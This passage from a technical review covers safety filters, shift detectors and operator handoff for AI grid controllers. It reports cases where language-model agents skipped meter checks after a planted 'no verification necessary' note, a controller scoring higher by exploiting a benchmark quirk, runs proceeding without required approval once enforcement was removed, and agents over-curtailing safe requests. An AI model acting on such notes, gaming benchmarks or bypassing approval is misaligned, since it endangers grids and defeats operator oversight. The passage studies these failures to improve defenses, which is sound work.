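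*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs that avoid this trap. One, model predictive shielding, simulates the controller's action for one interval, followed by a prepared fallback action for some time. It releases the controller's action only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the fallback can hold. In the battery example, the fallback is to start the plant. The filter lets the controller wait for the first two intervals. At ten minutes, waiting once more would leave only 15 minutes of charge for a 20-minute start, so the filter starts the plant.

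*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a related filter that searches for a workable backup path at every step instead of simulating a fixed one. The filter's safety guarantee depends on the path ending in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. A power grid has few such states because demand and weather keep changing, so in practice the guarantee lasts about as long as the forecast is accurate.

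If a filter's fallback is clumsy, the filter also overrules the controller when carrying on would have been safe. In a simulated hallway with a moving obstacle, Kim and colleagues found that two such filters kept sending a robot back to its shelter, so it never reached its goal. With a third filter, which considered several possible times for switching to the fallback, the controller stayed in charge for 87.5% of the steps and the robot reached its goal. This was a robot test with five trials per method, but a battery whose only fallback is to stop would have the same problem.

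How far ahead an AI should simulate an action depends on how the equipment fails. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated 118-node grid that normally simulates ten minutes ahead. The simulator disconnects a line immediately if its loading exceeds twice the limit, but a smaller overload trips the line only after lasting more than three five-minute steps. A ten-minute simulation may therefore not distinguish a brief overload from one that will eventually disconnect the line, so the controller also runs a 40-minute check when a line is overloaded. It completed 706 of 764 simulated weeks with the longer check and 688 without it.

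Simulation takes time, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) points out that grid controllers need most of this simulation near an overload, when decisions matter most. The delay looks manageable for five-minute dispatch, since Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds and took 10.2 seconds for the slowest. A protection relay must act within milliseconds, so it can't wait for such a check.

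### When no available action is safe

On a badly stressed grid, A(x) can be empty, meaning that no action, including doing nothing, keeps the grid within every limit. The projection formula then has no solution, so designers have to decide beforehand what the filter does instead.

The simplest response to a blocked command is to send nothing to the equipment and call for help. TwinGridShield does this by listing the limits that the command would have broken and passing the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. This is reasonable if the grid was well within its limits before the command was proposed. If a line was already overloaded, however, it keeps heating while the case awaits review.

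Krame Kadurha and colleagues' results suggest that doing nothing is a weak fallback. Their simulated grid has planned maintenance and sudden line outages. It lasted the full week in 152 of 764 runs with no control actions, compared with 706 with their controller.

Some of that lead comes from a quirk of the benchmark. The simulator starts no new sudden outage in a region while one of that region's listed lines is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. It does this without first simulating the consequences. This tactic raises the benchmark score, but on a real grid it would reduce the safety margin by removing a spare path and making the next outage more dangerous. Without disconnecting those lines, the controller still completed 679 weeks.

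If no candidate action improves on doing nothing, the controller does nothing, provided it predicts that every line will stay below 120% of its limit. Otherwise it tries adjusting generators and batteries, then reducing wind and solar output near the overloaded lines, then reducing it everywhere. It stops at the first step that offers an action the simulated grid survives. This fallback sequence doesn't include cutting off customers, which a real grid would need as the last step.

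When a line is already overloaded, the controller has to choose between imperfect actions. It ranks them partly by an overload cost, which for each overloaded line is:

200 × (1 + κ) × (ρ − 1)²

Here ρ is the line's loading as a fraction of its limit, and κ is the number of five-minute steps the line has been over its limit, capped at three. A line 10% over its limit adds a penalty of 4 in the first step and 8 in the third, so the controller gives more weight to a line that is about to trip. But the controller sums these penalties across lines, so it has the weakness that Zhou and colleagues proved for any single score.

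*FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to filter proposed actions. The network outputs an action even when none meets the safety condition, and it is trained to prioritize meeting that condition over staying close to the proposed action. Any guarantee is limited by the network's learning errors, so a grid would also need a conventional check on the network's output.

When a grid is already outside its limits, the rule from SiLR is a better starting point. It allows actions that cause no new breach and make no existing one materially worse. Among these, the filter should prefer the one that helps the line with the least time left on its emergency rating. If no action qualifies, the fallback action runs, and the operator should get a report giving the blocked proposal, the limit and the size of the predicted breach, the fallback now running, and the time left.

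A fallback that engineers approved as safe may become unsafe as grid conditions change. Stopping a battery, for example, is harmless on most afternoons but harmful when the battery is supporting a line. The filter should therefore simulate its fallback in every interval, even when the controller's proposals pass its checks.

### A filtered learning controller in simulation

Malik tested a filter of this kind with reinforcement learning in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator. He trained controllers on a 14-node grid, and the filter simulated each proposed action one step ahead. It vetoed the action if any line was predicted to exceed the threshold. The paper's formulas replace a vetoed action with the nearest safe one, but according to the appendix, the filter replaced it with doing nothing. The appendix also limits the controllers to doing nothing or disconnecting a single line, so they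 couldn't relieve an overload by moving generation.

Malik tested a "flat" controller and a hierarchical one, each with and without the filter. The flat controller chooses grid actions directly. In the hierarchical one, a high-level policy sets goals for the layout of the network and a lower level carries them out. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of a maximum of 200, and the average peak line loading as a percentage of the limit.

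| Version | Small grid, no forced outage | Small grid, forced outage | Large grid, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no filter | 164 steps, 92% | 50 steps, 121% | 200 steps, 88% |
| Flat, with filter | 188 steps, 89% | 158 steps, 114% | 200 steps, 91% |
| Hierarchical, no filter | Not reported | Not reported | 200 steps, 98% |
| Hierarchical, with filter | Not reported | 200 steps, 85% | 200 steps, 87% |

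The filter had its clearest effect on the flat controller after a forced outage, raising survival from 50 steps to 158. Peak line loading still averaged 114% of the limit, probably because the outage itself caused overloads that neither doing nothing nor disconnecting another line could clear.

The hierarchical controller with the filter did best after an outage, but most of the improvement must have come from the controller itself, because the filter intervened only 0.25 times per episode, compared with 23.6 times for the flat controller. Malik gives no outage result for the hierarchical controller without a filter, so we can't check this directly. On the large grid, all four versions survived every step, and the flat controller alone had almost the same peak loading as the full system. This test therefore doesn't support his conclusion that neither hierarchy nor filtering is enough by itself.

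The samples are also small. Malik averaged the ordinary small-grid results over 30 episodes and the outage results over 20, while another passage gives five episodes as the default. Surviving all 20 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues offer firmer evidence that simulating an action first is worthwhile. An existing optimiser, running alone with its published settings, completed only 70 of their 764 weeks, fewer than doing nothing, mostly because it ordered changes that the generators couldn't deliver. The same optimiser helped inside their controller, which simulates its proposals before using them. Removing it cut the number of completed weeks from 706 to 631. The controller has many other parts, so its results can't all be attributed to the simulated check. In the final test on unseen weeks, the controller completed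 189 of 208, and the other 19 ended early.

### Why zero unsafe releases proves little

Rafy's main result looks much stronger than Malik's. In 500 of his trials, TwinGridShield released none of the 421 unsafe proposals, while a check of the command's format alone released all of them. The proposals came from a random generator instead of a real language model, and in these trials it had an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe action. He ran the tests on a 14-node grid with a simplified power-flow model that ignores voltage.

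But Rafy used the filter's own model, grid state, line ratings and limits to decide which actions were unsafe. An action counted as unsafe if f̂(x, a) was outside S, and the filter released an action only if f̂(x, a) was inside S. No action can meet both conditions, so the count of unsafe actions released has to be zero however many trials he runs, unless the program has a bug. The result shows that the code follows its own rule, as Rafy himself points out, but not whether the rule matches a real grid.

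His second experiment is more useful. The filter kept its original model, while Rafy changed the grid on which he judged the outcome.

| Size of error | Unsafe actions accepted: demand at each node off by up to this much | Unsafe actions accepted: every true line rating lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

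The percentages are shares of the truly unsafe actions, not of everything the filter released. Errors in demand do less damage than errors in the ratings because they go in both directions and partly cancel, while the rating errors all go in the same direction. Rafy left out trials in which the altered grid was already unsafe before the action, so the figures don't cover the situation where an operator would most need the filter.

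Individual ratings on a grid can be 20% too high, though it is unlikely that all of them would be at once. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022) reports that inaccurate ratings can go undetected for long periods, often because nobody has compared the records with the equipment in the field. Certrec's *Florida Power & Light Co. Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6*, a compliance firm's summary of a 2025 penalty, reports that 153 of the utility's 1,822 transmission facilities (8.4%) had incorrect ratings. Certrec's *Mississippi Power Company (MPC) Noncompliant With FAC-009-1 R1* reports that another utility had to lower 15 ratings by between 7% and 44%, although it had not run the equipment above the corrected values. These were errors in equipment records, with no reported role for AI.

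In the triangle, a 20% error would mean that lines with a recorded emergency rating of 80 megawatts can carry only 64. The filter would still approve an 80-megawatt sale, and losing the direct line would overload the path through C by 25%. The filter could guard against this by using only 80% of every recorded rating, but that would cut the sale by another 16 megawatts, at a cost of $640 an hour, even on days when the records were right.

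NERC instead recommends checking the records by having staff walk through a share of the facilities each year, photograph the nameplates and compare them with the database. A utility that checks 20% a year covers everything in five years. NERC also wants the checkers to be independent of whoever maintains the ratings.

### When the filter reads the controller's data

Independence matters for the software too. A controller and its filter usually read the same state estimate and the same network records. If a record is wrong, the same error that leads the controller to propose an unsafe action also leads the filter to approve it.

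A filter is much more likely to catch mistakes caused by bad data if it has its own data. Suppose bad data lead the controller to choose an unsafe action in 1% of cases, and a filter with its own data misses 5% of those actions. Then an unsafe action gets through in 0.05% of cases. If the filter uses the same bad data, it may miss nearly all of them, and the figure is close to 1%. The independent system that State Grid's Sichuan company uses to cross-check its dispatch calculations should catch software errors, but it would catch a wrong line rating only if it got its ratings from a different source.

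Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this on a simulated local network with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. In each case, a group of solar owners asks to export more power, which would raise the voltage nearby. A request is safe if the voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value everywhere. Xia ran two separate models. One stood in for the real grid, and neither the controller nor the filter had access to it. The other was the operator's network twin, to which she could add errors. Her results, unlike Rafy's zero, therefore compare the filter's decisions with a model outside the filter.

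She made the 1,654 requests hard to judge on purpose, with every safe one leaving the voltage within 1% of its limit. With correct data, a filter based on the twin and standard tests for bad measurements approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones.

Then she introduced errors in the records. The most damaging was a wrong phase label. Local networks carry power on three live wires, called phases, and a small solar installation often connects to only one. If the records name the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. With this error, the filter approved 42% of the unsafe requests.

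Xia's alternative adds evidence from outside the twin. It takes readings from four customer meters where the twin predicts the largest rise, and applies a simple test at each:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ upper limit

It then tries half or a quarter of the requested increase and compares the change at the meters with the prediction. Suppose a meter reads 1.044 times the nominal voltage and the twin predicts a rise of 0.004. The sum is 1.048, below the limit of 1.05, so the request passes the first test. But if a mislabelled installation is actually on this wire and the true rise is 0.010, the voltage will reach 1.054. A half-size trial exposes the error because the voltage rises by 0.005 instead of 0.002.

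| Error in the records | Twin and data tests | Adding four meters | Adding meters and a trial step | Twin and data tests with 0.5% extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installation on the wrong phase | 42% | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Line impedance 60% above its recorded value | 24% | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Inverter's voltage control off, recorded as on | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Voltage regulator one step off its recorded setting | 14% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
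| Safe requests rejected when the records are right | 3% | 21% | 22% | 51% |

The first four rows show the share of unsafe requests that each filter approved. Using meters and a trial step together cut the share for phase-label errors from 42% to 12%. Some unsafe requests still got through, partly because the meters aren't fully independent of the faulty records, which the operator also uses to identify each meter's phase. The trial step was also often too small to reveal the error. In the example above, a quarter-size trial produces a discrepancy of only 0.0015, about the same as the random error in comparing two readings.

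An extra margin did about as well against phase errors and better against the others, but it rejected 51% of the safe requests. The figure is that high because Xia placed those requests close to the limit. On an ordinary day, with more room, a 0.5% margin would block far fewer. A modest margin is therefore a reasonable choice against accidental errors in the records, wherever the lost capacity matters little. The case for independent evidence is stronger where the grid runs close to its limits or where someone may be tampering with the data. When data were deliberately falsified, checking against independent evidence stopped most of the unsafe requests that a filter sharing the controller's data would have approved.

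A switch recorded in the wrong position is an easier error to catch. When the records contained this error, the ordinary tests for bad measurements stopped every unsafe request, but they also rejected every safe one until someone corrected the records. Rejecting every request is the right response, as long as the rejection reaches a person who can fix the record.

More accurate meters improve the check, but adding meters can make it reject more safe requests. Going from one meter to sixteen raised the share of safe requests rejected from 11% to 37%, because each extra reading is another chance for a meter's error to push a reading over the limit. A reading on demand takes minutes, so the check suits decisions about solar export but is too slow for decisions about frequency. Xia suggests keeping it for requests that the twin places close to a limit, because the check almost never rejects requests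 further away.

### Letting an agent decide whether to check

A language-model agent with access to the meters could do this checking itself, so a utility might hope to do without a compulsory filter. In November 2026, Xia tested that with three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. She gave them tools to run the twin, read meters and try out part of a request, and left the decision to them.

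The agents read meters without being told to in 89% to 100% of episodes. When the phase labels were wrong, a simple script that trusted the twin caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe requests, compared with four for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. The agents were also too cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power requested when the data were correct and the request was safe.

The habit of checking was easy to disrupt. When the data included a note that no verification was necessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place. Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions didn't clearly help. Under phase-label errors, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from zero to two for Opus. The samples are too small to distinguish these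 changes from chance. An independent filter applied to the agents' free decisions removed seven violations across the three models and added none.

In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the complete filter as a tool. In one version the filter was optional, and in the other the grid carried out only actions the filter had approved. When it was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring it didn't reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the filter was optional and 12 when it was required, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Chance could easily explain these differences. Nearly all the violations were actions the filter had approved, mostly because of wrong phase labels. For agents this careful, better records would help more than a stricter rule on using the filter.

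Making the check compulsory prevents violations by a controller that wouldn't otherwise run it. Xia also tested a script that never called the filter. It caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although it then released no power. For the two Claude models, compulsory checking reduced the power released by only 2 to 5 percentage points of what they could safely have released. That is a small loss for protection against an agent that skips the check one day, perhaps after a software update or a misleading note. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) removed the program that enforced their rules, and all 45 runs that needed an operator's approval went ahead without that approval.

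For the check to be compulsory, the agent must also have no other way to control the equipment. In Rafy's design, the language model has no credentials for the grid's controls, so it can only send a proposal to the filter. If a utility adds a filter but leaves the agent with its own login to the switching system, the agent can bypass the check.

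## Recognising conditions the controller was not built for

A safety filter relies on its model of the grid, and a learned controller relies on its training data. Both can go wrong when the grid changes in a way that neither covers. Engineers call a difference between training and current conditions distribution shift. It takes four main forms on a power grid, some of which don't show up in the controller's inputs.

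### New weather, networks, equipment and rules

The most obvious such condition is an input outside the range of the training data. On July 2, 2026, PJM's load reached a preliminary record of 168,158 megawatts, according to ReliabilityFirst, which monitors reliability in much of PJM's region. The previous summer record dated from August 2006, so training data from 2007 to 2025 would contain no summer load that high. PJM's planners were better prepared because their forecast had given a one-in-ten chance of a peak above 169,126 megawatts.

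A change in the network can alter how the controller's inputs relate to each other while each input still looks normal. In the triangle grid, losing the direct line sends the whole sale through C. If the controller's inputs don't include which lines are in service, or the network records are wrong, it will act as if the two paths still shared the flow.

Equipment can also start responding differently to the same conditions, as when data centres began disconnecting from the grid within seconds of a fault. Finally, the rules or prices can change while the physics stays the same. ERCOT's proposal to count only the worst copy of a repeated line limit would lower the effective price of some overloads, so a controller trained on the old prices would misjudge the new market.

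A learned controller can remain confident through all four. Many such controllers give each possible action a score z and convert the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

The controller's action probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so they can't show that every option is a guess. They can even become more extreme far from the training data. Suppose two actions have scores of 2x and x, where x is the number of standard deviations by which demand exceeds its average. The controller prefers the first action with a probability of 73% at x = 1, 95% at x = 3 and 99% at x = 5. If the training data stopped at x = 2, the controller is most confident where it has no data. When the network, equipment or rules change instead, the inputs may look ordinary, so the controller may be as confident as usual.

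### Four ways to detect a shift

Since the controller's own confidence is a poor guide, designers add separate detectors. One measures how far the current inputs are from the training data. Engineers compute the average training input, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each input varies and which inputs move together. For a new input x, the distance is:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

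The detector raises an alarm when D passes a threshold, such as the value that 99% of ordinary cases stay below. Suppose temperature and demand have a correlation of 0.9 in the summer data. An afternoon with both two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If temperature is equally high but demand is two standard deviations below average, the distance is 8.9, even though neither reading is extreme by itself. Demand may be low because part of the network has lost supply, or it may only appear low because some meters have stopped reporting.

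This detector covers only the quantities engineers include in x, so it misses a line outage if x leaves out line status. It also doesn't show whether a new condition is dangerous. Record sunshine on a grid with plenty of spare capacity can produce the same distance as record demand on a congested one.

A second approach is to train several models and measure how much their predictions disagree:

u(x) = √[(1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − f̄(x))²]

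Here M is the number of models, f_m(x) is the prediction of model m, and f̄(x) is the average prediction. Suppose five models predict the flow on a line as 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 megawatts. The average is 72 and u is 1.4. In less familiar conditions they might predict 48, 60, 72, 85 and 95. The average is still 72, below a limit of 80, but u is 16.8 and two of the models predict an overload. This method is weaker when the models are trained on the same data, because they share its gaps. If no data centre ever dropped off the grid in that data, all five models may predict that none will.

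Forecast-error monitoring compares predictions with what then happened. A common version accumulates errors that keep going in the same direction:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ/σ − k)

The forecast error eₜ is the actual value minus the predicted one, σ is the usual size of the error, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when C passes a threshold h, and a second sum with the sign reversed covers negative errors. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, errors that average 1.5σ add about 1 at each step, so an alarm comes after roughly half an hour of five-minute forecasts. This method can detect changes in the network or the equipment that never appear in the inputs, but only after the predictions have started to fail. It also needs a measurement to compare with each forecast, and such measurements are often missing at the edge of the grid.

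Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around each new forecast. Engineers set aside n cases that the model didn't train on and compute the error sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| for each, where yᵢ is the actual value and ŷᵢ the forecast. To get an interval that fails with a probability of at most α, they sort the errors and take q, the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The interval for the next case is:

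ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q

With 999 cases and α = 1%, q is the 990th smallest error. If q is 12 megawatts and the forecast flow is 72, the interval runs from 60 to 84, so the flow could exceed a limit of 80. Frequent misses, where the actual flow falls outside the interval, are also a sign of conditions the controller was not built for. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so about three misses are normal at α = 1%. If misses were independent, ten or more would happen on fewer than one day in a thousand.

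The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the errors, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new error then has a 1% chance of being among the ten largest. Under a shift, the new error is often more likely to be one of the largest, and the guarantee weakens to:

probability that the interval contains y ≥ 1 − α − d

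Here d is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between them. If d is 0.2, the guarantee drops from 99% to 79%. The value of d is generally unknown when the shift begins.

Even without a shift, the 99% coverage is an average, so the intervals could fail every time in the most difficult 1% of conditions, such as the hottest afternoons, and still meet the target. Adaptive versions widen the intervals after each miss, which brings the long-run miss rate back towards 1%, but the first miss may already have overloaded a line.

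### The arithmetic of false alarms

A controller that dispatches every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,051 false alarms in that time, or nearly three a day. Four such detectors with independent errors would raise false alarms on about 4,100 decisions a year, or 11 a day. If each line of a 186-line grid had its own detector, they would together raise an average of almost two false alarms every five minutes.

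Most alarms will be false because real shifts are rare. If 100 of the year's decisions involve unfamiliar conditions and the detector catches 90 of them, only 8% of its alarms will be genuine. Operators have limited attention and would probably start ignoring the alarms. Cutting false alarms to one a month requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8,760 decisions, and a threshold that strict will also miss more real shifts.

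Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, or about 11 a year, if false alarms were independent of each other. The improvement will be smaller in practice, because a model that underestimates demand at 3:00 on a hot afternoon will probably still do so at 3:05. Waiting for the second alarm also takes five minutes.

A better option is for the controller to take automatic precautions when a minor alarm occurs, without calling anyone. In the triangle, reducing the sale by 10 megawatts costs $400 an hour, or about $33 for one five-minute interval. Doing this for all 1,051 false alarms would cost about $35,000 a year. The operator would then need to see only the alarms that persist or indicate that a limit may be exceeded.

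### Learned controllers under errors and heavier uncertainty

Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, tested a controller that fixes overloads and voltage problems by cutting back solar panels, heat pumps and car chargers. They used the layout of a real German network with a simulated year of supply and demand, and the controller could measure and adjust only 10% of the connection points. The learned controller acted only when a separate classifier detected a violated limit.

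| Test condition | Reduction in total size of violations | Share of violations the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grid model and measurements | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| Realistic measurement noise | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Trained on a grid model with typical errors of 5% | 79.6% | 9.2% |

Measurement noise barely mattered, but errors in the grid model did considerable harm, probably because they don't average out as noise does. Hoppe and colleagues infer that the faulty model made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller often cut back too little. The classifier's false-alarm rate was slightly lower with the faulty model, at 0.1% compared with 0.2%, so anyone judging it by false alarms alone would have thought it was working better. The 79.6% figure comes from one mismatched version of one network, and a different set of errors could have made the controller cut back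 too much.

Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, tested controllers on larger swings in demand than they had met in training. They trained five controllers on a simulated grid with 36 substations, then stopped them from learning further. Each run lasted up to 3,000 five-minute steps, or a little over ten days. With ordinary swings in demand, every run reached the end.

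The researchers then made the swings 1.4 times as large. With uncorrected load forecasts, 45 of 50 runs reached the end, compared with 48 when a statistical method first corrected the forecasts using noisy measurements and 49 with the true loads. The controllers' average score fell by 9.6% with uncorrected forecasts and 5.2% with the true loads, so a little under half of the decline came from forecast errors. A utility could recover some of that loss by improving its load estimates, without retraining the controller.

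The 50 runs used only ten demand patterns, so the difference between 45 and 48 could be due to chance. The scores are stronger evidence, because the corrected forecasts gave a higher average score in nine of the ten patterns. The simulator ignores voltage and frequency, and the test changed only the size of the demand swings. Neither study tested a changed network layout, equipment that behaves in a new way, or new market rules.

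### Data centres that drop off within seconds

On July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's protection worked as designed, but nearby data centres switched to backup power. PJM's load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in 65 seconds (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The loss of demand raised the voltage, which led a second group of data centres to disconnect about a minute after the first. Frequency rose to 60.092 hertz.

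PJM reported that its control room brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes and that the grid's reliability was not significantly affected. Neither PJM nor Dominion, the local utility, mentions AI controlling the grid that day. They attribute the loss to data-centre equipment that is too sensitive to voltage disturbances.

PJM had lost about 1,500 megawatts of load in similar events in July 2024 and February 2025. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the load lost in July 2024 was all data-centre load. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale.

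These losses can depend on information that the grid operator doesn't have. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, describes a "3 strikes you're out" approach to protection, in which a data centre disconnects after repeated disturbances. Even with identical flows and voltages, whether a disturbance disconnects a data centre could therefore depend on how many disturbances its protection system has already counted.

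NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) describes numerous disconnections of large loads since 2022 that planning studies hadn't predicted. After an alert in September 2025, NERC found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert, the third in its history. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to large drops and oscillations that happened within seconds, leaving operators little or no room to respond.

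The alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), covers "computational loads", which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. It lists seven actions, including collecting the sites' protection settings, testing sites before they connect, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress, but the actions are not mandatory. The alert addresses how these loads behave, not AI that dispatches the grid.

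A controller trained on data from before July 2024 would probably have seen many sudden losses of generation but few or no losses of demand as large as the one on July 22, so it would have had little reason to keep plants ready to reduce output quickly. Its inputs that morning could have looked ordinary until the fault, so neither a distance detector nor an ensemble would necessarily have reacted. Forecast-error monitoring would have reacted, but only after the load was lost. Retraining on data up to the end of 2025 would have helped only partly, because the earlier PJM losses were about two-fifths the size of this one.

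Engineers therefore have to add such events instead of waiting for them to appear in the data. NERC asks planners to identify credible events that would disconnect many computational loads at once and include them in their studies. Utilities should use the same list to train the controller and set up its safety filter. NERC also asks planners to review their studies when a site changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. That would also be a sensible time to retest the controller.

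A sudden drop in measured load can also mean that meters have failed. If the load has really dropped, plants have to reduce output, but if the meters are wrong, reducing output would create a shortage. Frequency helps distinguish the two cases because it rises when real demand disappears. The controller also has to prepare for the load to return. In July, the data centres reconnected within 30 minutes, so shutting down slow-starting plants could have left the grid short of power.

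The equipment's behaviour will probably change again. PJM expects that in 2027 NERC's standards will include minimum requirements for staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances. If data centres then become less likely to disconnect, a controller trained on events from 2026 could hold more margin than it needs.

### What a flag should contain

An operator can do little with a message that gives only an anomaly score of 0.97. A useful flag identifies the unfamiliar condition, the limit at risk and the time left to act. For a line whose flow is rising steadily, the time left is:

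time left = (limit − present flow) / rate of increase

If power is at 74 megawatts and rising by 0.5 megawatts a minute, the operator has 12 minutes before it reaches the 80-megawatt limit. If it could plausibly be rising by 1 megawatt a minute, the flag should show 6 minutes.

After the first drop in July, a useful flag would have shown that about 3,000 megawatts of demand had disappeared in northern Virginia, that rising frequency confirmed the loss, and that the training data contained no event of that size. It would have identified high voltage as the limit at risk and warned that more data centres might disconnect. It should also have made clear that the controller couldn't reliably estimate the time left, because it wouldn't have had the sites' protection settings.

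The controller's response should depend on the kind of shift.

| Kind of shift | Detector most likely to react | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Distance or ensemble disagreement | Widen the margins |
| New network | Distance if line status is an input, otherwise forecast errors | Allow only actions checked on an updated network twin |
| New equipment behaviour | Forecast errors, once the behaviour has appeared | Widen the margins and allow only small, reversible actions |
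| New rules or prices | Errors in price forecasts, though staff should announce the change first | Stop using the controller until it passes tests under the new rules |

The controller can use forecast errors to set the size of the extra margin. In the earlier example, a line with an 80-megawatt limit and a typical forecast error of 3 megawatts could carry 70.7 megawatts. If recent errors have doubled to 6 megawatts, the same rule lowers the schedule to 80 − 3.09 × 6 = 61.5 megawatts. At the triangle's prices, this reduction costs about $370 an hour.

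Wider margins help only if the controller's model of the grid is still roughly correct. If a line has changed position or the equipment has become unpredictable, limiting the controller's actions is safer. It might still change a generator's output by a few megawatts at a time but lose permission to switch lines. If its predictions keep failing even then, it should stop and use a fallback action that doesn't rely on them.

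The fallback can be simple. Hu and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that matched generation to demand while steering the battery back towards half charge. It lasted the full 3,000 steps in all five scenarios and scored an average of 2,952, compared with 2,913 for the learned controllers with the same information. Both tests used true loads and ordinary demand swings, so the rule still needs testing under the conditions that would trigger it.

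The controller shouldn't regain its full permissions as soon as the anomaly score drops. If the score hovers around the threshold, the controller could switch in and out of restricted operation every five minutes, changing the output of plants each time. A utility can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for lifting the restrictions than for imposing them, and by requiring several hours of accurate forecasts first. After a change in the network, equipment or rules, the utility should also update the network twin and retest the controller, because a quiet afternoon may not have tested the part that changed.

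## When to hand the decision to a human operator

A flag that gives the time left before the grid reaches its limit also helps the controller decide whether to wait for an operator. Waiting makes sense if the operator can answer within that time and the answer is likely to be better than what the controller would do alone.

### A rule for deferring

Let T be the time until the grid reaches the limit, A the time an action needs to take effect, and R the time an operator needs to read the request, study it and answer. The controller can ask first if:

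R < T − A

T should be the shortest plausible time, and R should be the time a slow answer takes rather than an average one, because the operator may be handling several problems at once. T can also drop suddenly, as it does in blackouts once lines start tripping one after another, so the controller has to keep recalculating it while it waits.

If there is time to ask, the controller compares two expected losses:

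acting alone: p_c × L

asking first: (1 − q) × p_o × L + q × F + w

Here p_c is the probability that the controller chooses the wrong action, p_o is the probability that the operator does so after seeing the controller's proposal, and L is the loss from a wrong action. The probability that no answer arrives in time is q, in which case the fallback action runs, with a loss of F. The last term, w, is the loss from waiting and from using the operator's attention. The comparison applies only to actions that have passed the safety filter, so it determines who chooses among them and never justifies breaching a limit.

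Suppose a line's emergency rating allows its current flow for only 15 minutes. Moving generation to relieve the line takes 6 minutes, so the correction must start by minute 9. The controller should immediately send its proposal to the operator, who needs 4 minutes to answer, and keep a fallback ready for minute 9. If it first spends 6 minutes looking for a better plan, the operator will have only 3 minutes to answer.

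Suppose the controller would get 2% of such cases wrong, at a loss of $500,000 each. Its expected loss from acting alone is $10,000. Suppose also that the operator misses the deadline 5% of the time, which triggers a fallback costing $20,000, and gets 1% of the other cases wrong. With $500 for waiting and the operator's attention, the expected loss from asking is $4,750 + $1,000 + $500 = $6,250, so the controller should ask.

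The fallback keeps the expected loss from asking low. Without one, a missed deadline might cost the full $500,000, which would raise that loss to about $30,000, and the controller would do better to act alone. These dollar figures are illustrative, and a utility will find its own probabilities hard to estimate. It can measure R much more easily from the records of past shifts.

When a plant disconnects and frequency falls, there may be no time to ask the operator. Suppose a small 60-hertz grid has 10,000 megawatts of machines running with an inertia constant (H) of 3 seconds, and loses a plant producing 500 megawatts. Frequency falls at 60 × 500 / (2 × 3 × 10,000) = 0.5 hertz per second. If relays start cutting off customers at half a hertz below normal, frequency reaches that level in one second. The operator would need four minutes. A language-model agent would also be too slow, since the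 one that Mylonas and colleagues built takes about two seconds to answer a single request.

In this case batteries and plants have to respond to the local frequency through settings that engineers approved in advance. The controller should then tell the operator how much power the equipment is supplying and how long it can continue. If batteries holding 250 megawatt-hours are supplying the missing 500 megawatts, they will last 30 minutes. If a replacement plant takes 15 minutes to start, the operator has 15 minutes to choose one, so within seconds of the fault the controller can go back to asking before it acts.

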